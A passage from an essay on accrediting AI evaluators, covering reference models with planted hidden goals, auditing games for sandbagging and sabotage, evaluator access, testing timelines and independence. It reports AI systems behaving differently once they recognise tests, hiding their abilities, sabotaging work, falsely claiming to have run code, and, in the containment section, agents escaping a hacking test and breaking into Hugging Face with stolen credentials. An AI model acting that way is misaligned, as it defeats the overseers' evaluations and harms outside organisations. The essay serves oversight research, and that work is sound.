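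A model that recognises tests could mislead every evaluator at once. In the fraud and leakage tests, agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation, and some then carried out the harmful task. A more capable model might notice the simulation and behave well, and the evaluators would agree that it was safe.

When the agreed value comes from the participants' consensus, an evaluator can fail a proficiency test for finding a capability that the others missed. Suppose nine evaluators report that a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, and a tenth finds a way of prompting it that raises the score to 60%. With an allowed standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the tenth gets a z-score of 8 and fails. The nine keep their accreditation, and any government that relies on their reports underestimates the model's score by 40 percentage points.

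## Reference tasks and models with known capabilities

The tenth evaluator failed because the organiser could compare its score only with the other nine. If the organiser had built the model and knew that it could solve 60% of the tasks, the tenth evaluator would have passed and the other nine would have failed. Chemistry laboratories routinely use reference materials for this kind of check, and researchers have begun to build AI models that might serve the same purpose.

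### What a reference material does for a laboratory

A certified reference material is a substance with a carefully measured property, whose value the producer states in a certificate. A laboratory tests the material as it would a customer's sample and compares its result with the certified value.

Suppose a producer fills 1,000 bottles with powdered paint that contains 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram, the American limit for paint on toys. The producer has to show that every bottle has practically the same lead content (homogeneity) and that this content will not change before the expiry date (stability). It also has to assign a value for the lead content, usually by measuring it with two independent methods or having several expert laboratories measure it. Different methods are useful because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, repeating a measurement reduces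 random error but not systematic bias.

Each step adds uncertainty. If the sources of uncertainty are independent, the producer combines them like this:

u = √(u²(assigned value) + u²(differences between bottles) + u²(storage))

Uncertainties of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 milligrams combine to √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 milligrams. Certificates normally give double the combined uncertainty, so this one would give 90 ± 1.4 milligrams. If a laboratory measures 100 milligrams with a small uncertainty of its own, it has a fault that it needs to find.

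The material must also behave like real samples in the test, a property chemists call commutability. Powder dissolves more easily than a coat of paint on a plastic doll, so a laboratory could measure the powder correctly and still miss some of the lead on the doll. Producers check for this by measuring both the reference material and real samples with several methods. If two methods agree on the real samples but disagree on the reference material, the material is a poor substitute for real samples.

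Accreditation bodies already accredit producers of reference materials, and these producers fall within Global ACI's remit, according to the page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). An organisation that made reference models for AI could therefore seek recognition abroad through the same system that laboratories use.

### What could play that part for AI

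One candidate is a fixed set of tasks with human baselines, which are records of skilled people's performance on the same tasks. Such a set gives scores a common meaning, as METR's hours of human work do, but it does not establish what score a particular model should get. The baselines are also uncertain. If three people take one, two and six hours over a task, the ordinary average is three hours, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the slowest person, is about 2.3.

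Another candidate is a frozen open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every copy of the file is identical and does not decay, so it is more homogeneous and stable than any powdered reference material. The certificate would still have to specify the hardware and software that run the model, because these can change its answers. Establishing the assigned value is harder, because people can learn what the model does only by testing it, and the result depends on how they test it.

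Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how large this effect can be. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another and a panel of judge models scores the result from 1 to 10. In one pairing of models, the score for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. In another pairing, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditing model could draw on a real codebase. A certificate that gave a single cheating score for either tested model would be meaningless unless it also specified the procedure.

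When a result depends on how it is measured, chemists can prescribe the method. European rules limit how much lead migrates out of a toy into dilute acid. That amount depends on the acid, the temperature and the time, so the standard prescribes all three. A reference value for a frozen model could likewise apply only to a prescribed harness and budget. But comparing an evaluator's result with that value would then test only whether the evaluator can follow the prescription, not whether it can draw out everything a model can do.

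The remaining candidate is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden property, so its assigned value does not depend on consensus among evaluators.

| Requirement | Task set with human baselines | Frozen open-weight model | Model with a planted property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Yes | Yes, on the same hardware and software | Yes, on the same hardware and software |
| Stability | Until the tasks leak or become too easy | Weights never change | Weights never change, but the answer can leak |
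| Assigned value | People's times or scores | Consensus, or a prescribed procedure | Known from its construction, but needs checking |
| Uncertainty | Spread between people | Spread between evaluators | Few estimates so far |
| Similarity to real cases | Depends on the tasks | A real model, but an ageing one | Disputed |

### How well auditors found planted properties

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic and its collaborators, described the first prominent experiment. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, whereas the others also had its weights and training data. A test of evaluators therefore has to give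 them all the same access to the same model, or the results will partly reflect differences in access.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings found it in 42%. The researchers had also used this problem to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

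Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test of human auditors. Sandbagging means concealing a model's true ability during an evaluation. A team of three or four people from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners built five models, and a similar team had to decide which of them were sandbagging. The builders had to prove in advance which models were sandbagging. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task once they restored its full ability, and each of the others had to score within five points of the model it came from.

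After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three clean ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Guessing at random would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

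Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagging model to its full score, but it sometimes raised the scores of clean models too, so the auditors could not use it to identify sandbaggers reliably. An evaluator may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without being able to tell whether the model was hiding it. An accreditor could assess these skills separately and give an evaluator a scope for measuring capability only, which is often all a regulator needs.

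*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with easier targets. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two clean ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's report and scores had exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the averages and the summary. An accreditor who looked only at summary scores could miss such evidence too.

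The largest collection of test items is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 models, with four versions of a model for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

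The items varied widely in difficulty. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Two evaluators could get very different marks because one was given harder models, so an organiser would have to measure each item's difficulty beforehand. Researchers are starting to work on this. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) covers 104 audits in which 25 people looked for planted sabotage in records of AI experiments, and it includes an exercise in forecasting how well auditors would do on each record.

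### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose an accreditation body gives an evaluator eight models, some with a planted property and some without, and asks whether each one has it. The evaluator needs at least seven correct answers to pass. A guesser has 256 equally likely sets of answers, of which one is perfect and eight contain a single mistake, so it passes 9 ÷ 256 = 3.5% of the time. But an evaluator who is right 80% of the time passes with probability 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 0.8⁸ = 0.50, so the accreditation body would turn away about half of the evaluators this good.

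If the pass mark were lowered to six, about 14% of guessers would pass, so the only remedy is to use more models. The test needs 23 models and a pass mark of 16 to pass at least 90% of such evaluators and fewer than 5% of guessers.

| Test | Right 50% of the time (guesser) | Right 60% | Right 80% | Right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, 7 correct | 3.5% pass | 10.6% | 50.3% | 94.3% |
| 23 models, 16 correct | 4.7% | 23.7% | 92.8% | Over 99.9% |

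Nearly a quarter of the evaluators who are right only 60% of the time pass even the longer test. A test would need more than 40 models to exclude them almost as reliably as guessers are excluded.

The time a test takes depends on how well the models hide the property. The first phase of the sandbagging test allowed 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 23 models would take 736 hours, or more than four weeks for a team of four, which is more than most evaluators could spare. For saboteurs that made no attempt at concealment, the Anthropic researcher needed at most 24 minutes per model, plus the automated work. An accreditor could run a test with many easy items or a few hard ones, but could only rarely run one with many hard items. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

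Evaluators also use up the reference items because, as Anthropic points out, people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic adds that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. AI agents can start afresh each time, so an accreditation body could test an evaluator's automated tools on hundreds of models and its staff on a handful. The staff test is still necessary because a person rescued the Anthropic audit.

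The scoring rule matters as much as the number of models. The AuditBench agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, and the study of sabotaged experiments did not penalise wrong guesses. These rules suit research into what auditors can find, but an accreditor that adopted them would reward evaluators for reporting every suspicion. A false alarm can keep a safe model off the market, so correct verdicts on clean models need to count as much as those on flawed ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an AI auditor look for hidden goals in several models, one of which had none. When the prompt did not let the model deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had none. The auditor also tended to find a planted behaviour's topic more easily than its exact trigger, so the organiser needs to decide in advance how to score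 partly correct answers.

### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

A test with planted properties is useful only if evaluators who do well on it also do well on ordinary models. This is uncertain because planted properties may be easier or harder to detect than naturally occurring ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues think the sandbagging models they built may be harder to detect than models that came to sandbag by accident, yet easier to restore to full performance than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

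AuditBench gives some evidence that success does not transfer well, even between planted items. It uses two ways of planting each behaviour and two kinds of training to discourage the model from admitting it. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest type. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. By the chemists' check, these models cannot substitute for one another, because the best method on one type loses its advantage on another. An accreditor who used only the easiest type would pass evaluators who had the right tool for that type.

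There is less evidence about misbehaviour that was not planted. Shortly after Anthropic's successful audit of planted saboteurs, METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more. The planted test still has some value, because the saboteurs did far worse things than the behaviour METR noticed, but a perfect score on blatant cases is only weak evidence that an audit would catch subtle ones.

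One reply is to use natural behaviours as reference items once researchers have established them by more than one method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. In a large search for misbehaviour, other researchers had found prompts that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues then trained a small part of the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, expecting it to learn fastest what it already tended to do. With 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours.

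Two quite different methods therefore agreed about a property that nobody had planted, much as a producer measures lead in two ways before signing a certificate. The agreement is weaker for the absent behaviours, because a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong places. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

Planted and natural properties also get mixed up. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities already in their base model, so an auditor could get no credit for reporting a genuine problem. In Anthropic's test, one of the two clean models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Chemists can buy blank samples with practically no lead in them, but there is no equivalent language model without faults. Organisers should therefore let evaluators submit evidence for unexpected findings and correct the answer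 key when the evaluators are right, as with the high scorer in a proficiency test.

### Leaks, ageing and mistakes in the items

Test items lose value as soon as people or models learn the answers. AuditBench released all 56 models with a list of their behaviours, so they work well for practice but can't serve as a blind test. Even a partial leak makes a test much easier to pass by guessing. In the test with 23 models, a guesser who already knew the answers for six would need only ten right out of the other 17, and would pass 31% of the time instead of 4.7%. An accreditor would need a private stock of models and would have to retire each one after a few uses.

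An evaluator's AI agents could also look up the answer during the test. Accreditors could copy the design of *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for flaws planted in medical models. The researchers checked that flawed and clean versions of all 32 models answered in the same form. They cut the auditing model off from the network, logged every command it ran, and reviewed those in which it tried to look inside the test software instead of querying the medical model.

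Ageing affects reference tasks more than reference models. Once a task set becomes too easy, skilled and careless evaluators both report scores near 100%. Frozen models keep their properties, but an evaluator who can handle a model from 2024 may be unable to evaluate a newer one that recognises tests. A producer could release new models every year, at a recurring expense, and have evaluators test old and new ones together for one round to show how the marks compare.

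Reference tasks can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as little as 84%. The article also reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher. An accreditor who treated high scores as a sign of good work would have favoured the evaluator whose model had memorised the most.

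Epoch AI, a research organisation, found even more to correct in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems. Its revised version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mathematicians had written these problems for the set, with definite answers. Each reference value therefore has to include the version of the task set, and evaluators accredited on an old version may need to be retested.

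Models with planted properties need the same scrutiny. Before using the smaller AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one clearly showed its stated behaviour compared with the model it came from, using criteria set in advance. Only seven of 13 passed. Their criteria may have been stricter than the makers', but an evaluator who found no planted behaviour in one of the other six would have had a reasonable case. A second laboratory should confirm every planted property before accreditation depends on it.

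### Public bodies that could supply reference items

Developers and research groups made most of these reference tasks and models for their own studies. An accreditation system would need a producer that maintains and corrects them and does not sell evaluations. National metrology institutes play this role for physical quantities by maintaining their countries' measurement standards, and two have begun programmes on AI.

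Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) opened its Centre for AI Measurement in November 2026. The centre has £10.5 million of public money, according to UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026). According to the notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site, the government awarded NPL the contract directly, with estimated dates from April 2026 to March 2030. If the money covers all four years, it comes to about £2.6 million a year.

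NPL's Centre for AI Measurement aims to make tests of AI systems more robust, repeatable and comparable. *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* includes methods for defining what a test measures in its planned work. Those definitions should come first, because a certificate cannot assign a value to an undefined quantity. NPL had already argued in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that such institutes should take a leading role in building confidence in AI. The claim is plausible, but NPL has an interest in it, and its experience with physical standards does not include eliciting capabilities that a model does not readily show. NPL would probably have to work with the AI Security Institute to make models with planted capabilities, and keep that work separate from the institute's own evaluators if they were to take the test.

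In the United States, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in an isolated environment on data the developers have never seen. NIST (2026) describes this isolation in its road map as a way to keep test data out of training data. The programme begins with models that interpret images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute datasets and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them. NIST will admit only a few outside models and tasks at first and expand the programme over four phases.

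AITE deals well with leaks, and NIST promises common data, metrics and scoring in its *FAQs*. But AITE tests models rather than evaluators, and NIST is the only laboratory. To test evaluators, NIST could score an open-weight model itself, let outside teams run their own harnesses on the same model inside the isolated environment, and compare the results. For narrow tasks with clear answers, that would give accreditors a reference value independent of the evaluators being judged. AITE's first subjects are fairly far from the dangerous capabilities that frontier evaluators test, and NIST cautions that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

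## Reports on evaluators at work

Models with planted properties test what an evaluator can find when it has the model, good tools and enough time. In real evaluations, the developer decides how much access, tooling and time the evaluator gets. The files of today's evaluators therefore reflect both their skill and their bargaining position, and an accreditation assessor would have to work out which explained a thin report.

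### What evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. Developers often limit evaluators to black-box access and tell them little about the model, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, the team with black-box access was the only one that failed to find the hidden goal.

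Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels, which they believe match the three readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. The lowest might suit a minor update, the middle one a significant increase in capability, and the highest a model whose release depends on the evaluation. An accreditor could use these levels to specify access in a scope of accreditation. But an evaluation is partly meant to establish how much capability has increased, so evaluators would need a way to get more access partway through.

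Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to get round its protections, and word probabilities can reveal a model's size. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A confidentiality agreement does little about what people remember. The other precautions Charnock and colleagues suggest are easy for an assessor to inspect, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Accreditation may therefore help evaluators most on security, by giving developers one less reason to keep them out.

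Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, using their own methods. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI developers on their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates. If an evaluator had received only early versions, country B could not be sure that the evaluator had tested the model on sale.

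### How long they had

The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of systemic risk, and the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out evaluations of undisclosed length, so it may not represent the industry. The last row of this selection comes from NPR.

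| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

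METR came closest to the norm with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before the release. For Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but later disclosed that it had received only four.

Apollo Research responded differently to a short testing period. It received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It concluded that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one from Apollo. An assessor should credit SecureBio for stating its limits and Apollo for declining to report what it could not support.

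An accreditation body could penalise an evaluator for accepting too little time, but it could not stop the developer from then finding a less scrupulous evaluator or doing without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A shared minimum period would change this if every accredited evaluator had to refuse anything shorter and the law required developers to use an accredited evaluator. If only one of those conditions were met, the evaluators who refused would lose the work.

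### Who can change the report

In 2025 OpenAI reviewed METR's reports on two of its models before publication. The conclusions stayed the same, but METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft from one report because OpenAI considered such drafts confidential (METR, 2025).

METR got better terms in a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None had the right to approve the public report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

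The companies still had some influence. Each could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Each could also redact information about itself, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributed some of these choices to needing good working relationships.

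ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to look for risks to their impartiality. METR has looked harder than most evaluators and published what it found. An accreditation assessor could judge better than the public whether METR has reduced those risks enough, because the assessor could read the omitted claims in confidence. A regulator in country B would have to rely on that assessor, and might also want the comparisons between companies that METR avoided making.

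### Who pays

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but the companies give it access to their products and don't charge it for all the computing power it uses. In one report, it said that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. When Adan and colleagues coded who controls an evaluator's resources, they counted philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

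Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, that they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares paid AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues add that standard terms of engagement would make shopping for a lenient auditor harder.

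Pooled funding would remove evaluators' financial reason to please developers. But METR, which takes no fee, still held back claims to protect its relationships, so evaluators with pooled funding would still depend on developers for access. Pooled funding would most help evaluators who are now paid by the companies they assess.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and according to NPR, neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a specialist non-profit could, but it also has more to gain from staying on good terms. An assessor checking impartiality would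 want to know whether the people who sell Anthropic's tools have any say over the evaluators' pay or careers.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that his company would match Anthropic's pledge and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The limits in this table come from the assessors' accounts and OpenAI's announcement.

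| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Substantive talks with staff outside an approved list must go through OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
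| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Nothing published about models that stay internal |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may explain publicly how any restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

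Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-level". For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

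In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its judgements against the published terms. Those terms largely support these two objections.

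Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot's choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is least convinced by Goodfire's part, which looks to him much like contract work. An accreditor might agree and classify it as consultancy, which certifiers may not provide to clients they audit.

The evaluators' different terms also make it hard to rely on their results abroad. If Apollo and Transluce reached different conclusions about the same model, an official in country B could not easily tell whether their methods or their access explained the difference. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so country B would learn nothing about those models from Transluce.

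OpenAI must also approve Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but a developer that runs them can also keep out an investigator it finds inconvenient. An accreditation body could run the same checks and give the developer less reason to insist on a veto.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees being free to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research had also investigated the incident, from outside the company, and Korbak was their main technical contact.

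Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR had been his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as believing the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

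OpenAI says that all three fired safety researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written, which included keeping its promise of embedded evaluators. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

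The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, the effect on other employees is much the same, since they saw colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with evaluators and cannot tell exactly what was allowed. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved lists in the November pilot partly meet that request, though probably more restrictively than the three had hoped.

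An accreditation body could examine how an evaluator handles information that a developer's employee gives it outside the agreed channels, which would reassure developers. But the body has no authority over how developers treat their own staff, so protecting those employees is a matter for contracts and whistleblower laws. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Accreditation could be a simple way to prove that they do.

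### A few hundred people

Embedding evaluators takes a lot of labour in a field that probably has only a few hundred full-time specialists. Apollo's team of six worked for four months, or two person-years. If five developers each hosted four such teams twice a year, the work would take 80 person-years annually, more than a quarter of the labour in a 300-person field.

The specialists also know one another. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs "required skills" against "potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has experience in the much older field of nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary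 expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

The same people recur among those who write the rules. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, is the first author of its AEF-1 standard and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and others, including staff of METR and Apollo Research. Two of that paper's authors also worked on Charnock's access levels. This overlap is natural in a new field, and such people are well placed to write the standards. But *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an accreditation programme for auditors, and an accreditation body seeking technical experts to run one would probably recruit from much the same group. That would do little to counter the "monoculture" described in the essay for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

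Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, but new ways of thinking have to come from outside both fields. They could come from conventional security laboratories, universities and government agencies, and consortia could bring in specialists whom no single evaluator employs. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author of the "monoculture" essay, and his colleagues list many necessary areas of expertise, including mental health, privacy and physical safety.

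### Containing the models under test

In 2026 the safety of the tests themselves became an issue, as evaluations failed to keep agents away from real systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped in July from a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information that would help with their task. METR's August report counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

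California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations while it improved its own precautions.

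ISO/IEC 17025 would not cover containment well, because its rules on a laboratory's surroundings protect the results from outside contamination rather than protecting the outside world from the test. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens follow separate biosafety rules for this reason, and an accreditation scheme for cyber evaluators would need an equivalent. It could require live monitoring, someone with the authority to stop a run at any hour, and prompt reports to anyone affected.

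An accreditor could also test containment by putting a decoy computer just outside the permitted area and having an agent try to reach it. The evaluator would pass if it blocked the agent, or noticed and stopped the run in time. If the model runs on the developer's systems, the test would have to include them, because embedded evaluators depend on barriers that others built. Cutting every connection is a safe default, but it can distort the results. In the institutes' joint exercise, both models failed a task because the test machine could not find a website.

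The investigation of the Hugging Face incident also tested the evaluators' competence under pressure. Two people from METR and one from Redwood had six days on site. To read all 70,000 messages and files in eight-hour days, each would have had to get through about eight a minute. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An assessor would ask how the team had checked the agents, as with any other equipment. Three people could hardly have done that thoroughly in six days, however competent they were.

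### Access by law

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety employees, and leave editorial control to the evaluators. An accreditation body can check whether an evaluator's contract includes these terms, but it cannot make a developer offer them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to support a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, which would help discipline evaluators. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

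O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes in the company. A badly drafted requirement could well have that effect. But voluntary cooperation has often given evaluators about a week, and a legal minimum of 20 business days would be five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

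## Accreditation cycles and the pace of model releases

SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. An accreditation body can take more than six months to add one test to a laboratory's scope, and may then wait up to two years before visiting the laboratory again. If methods change faster than that, an evaluator could be accredited only for tests it no longer runs.

### How long accreditation takes

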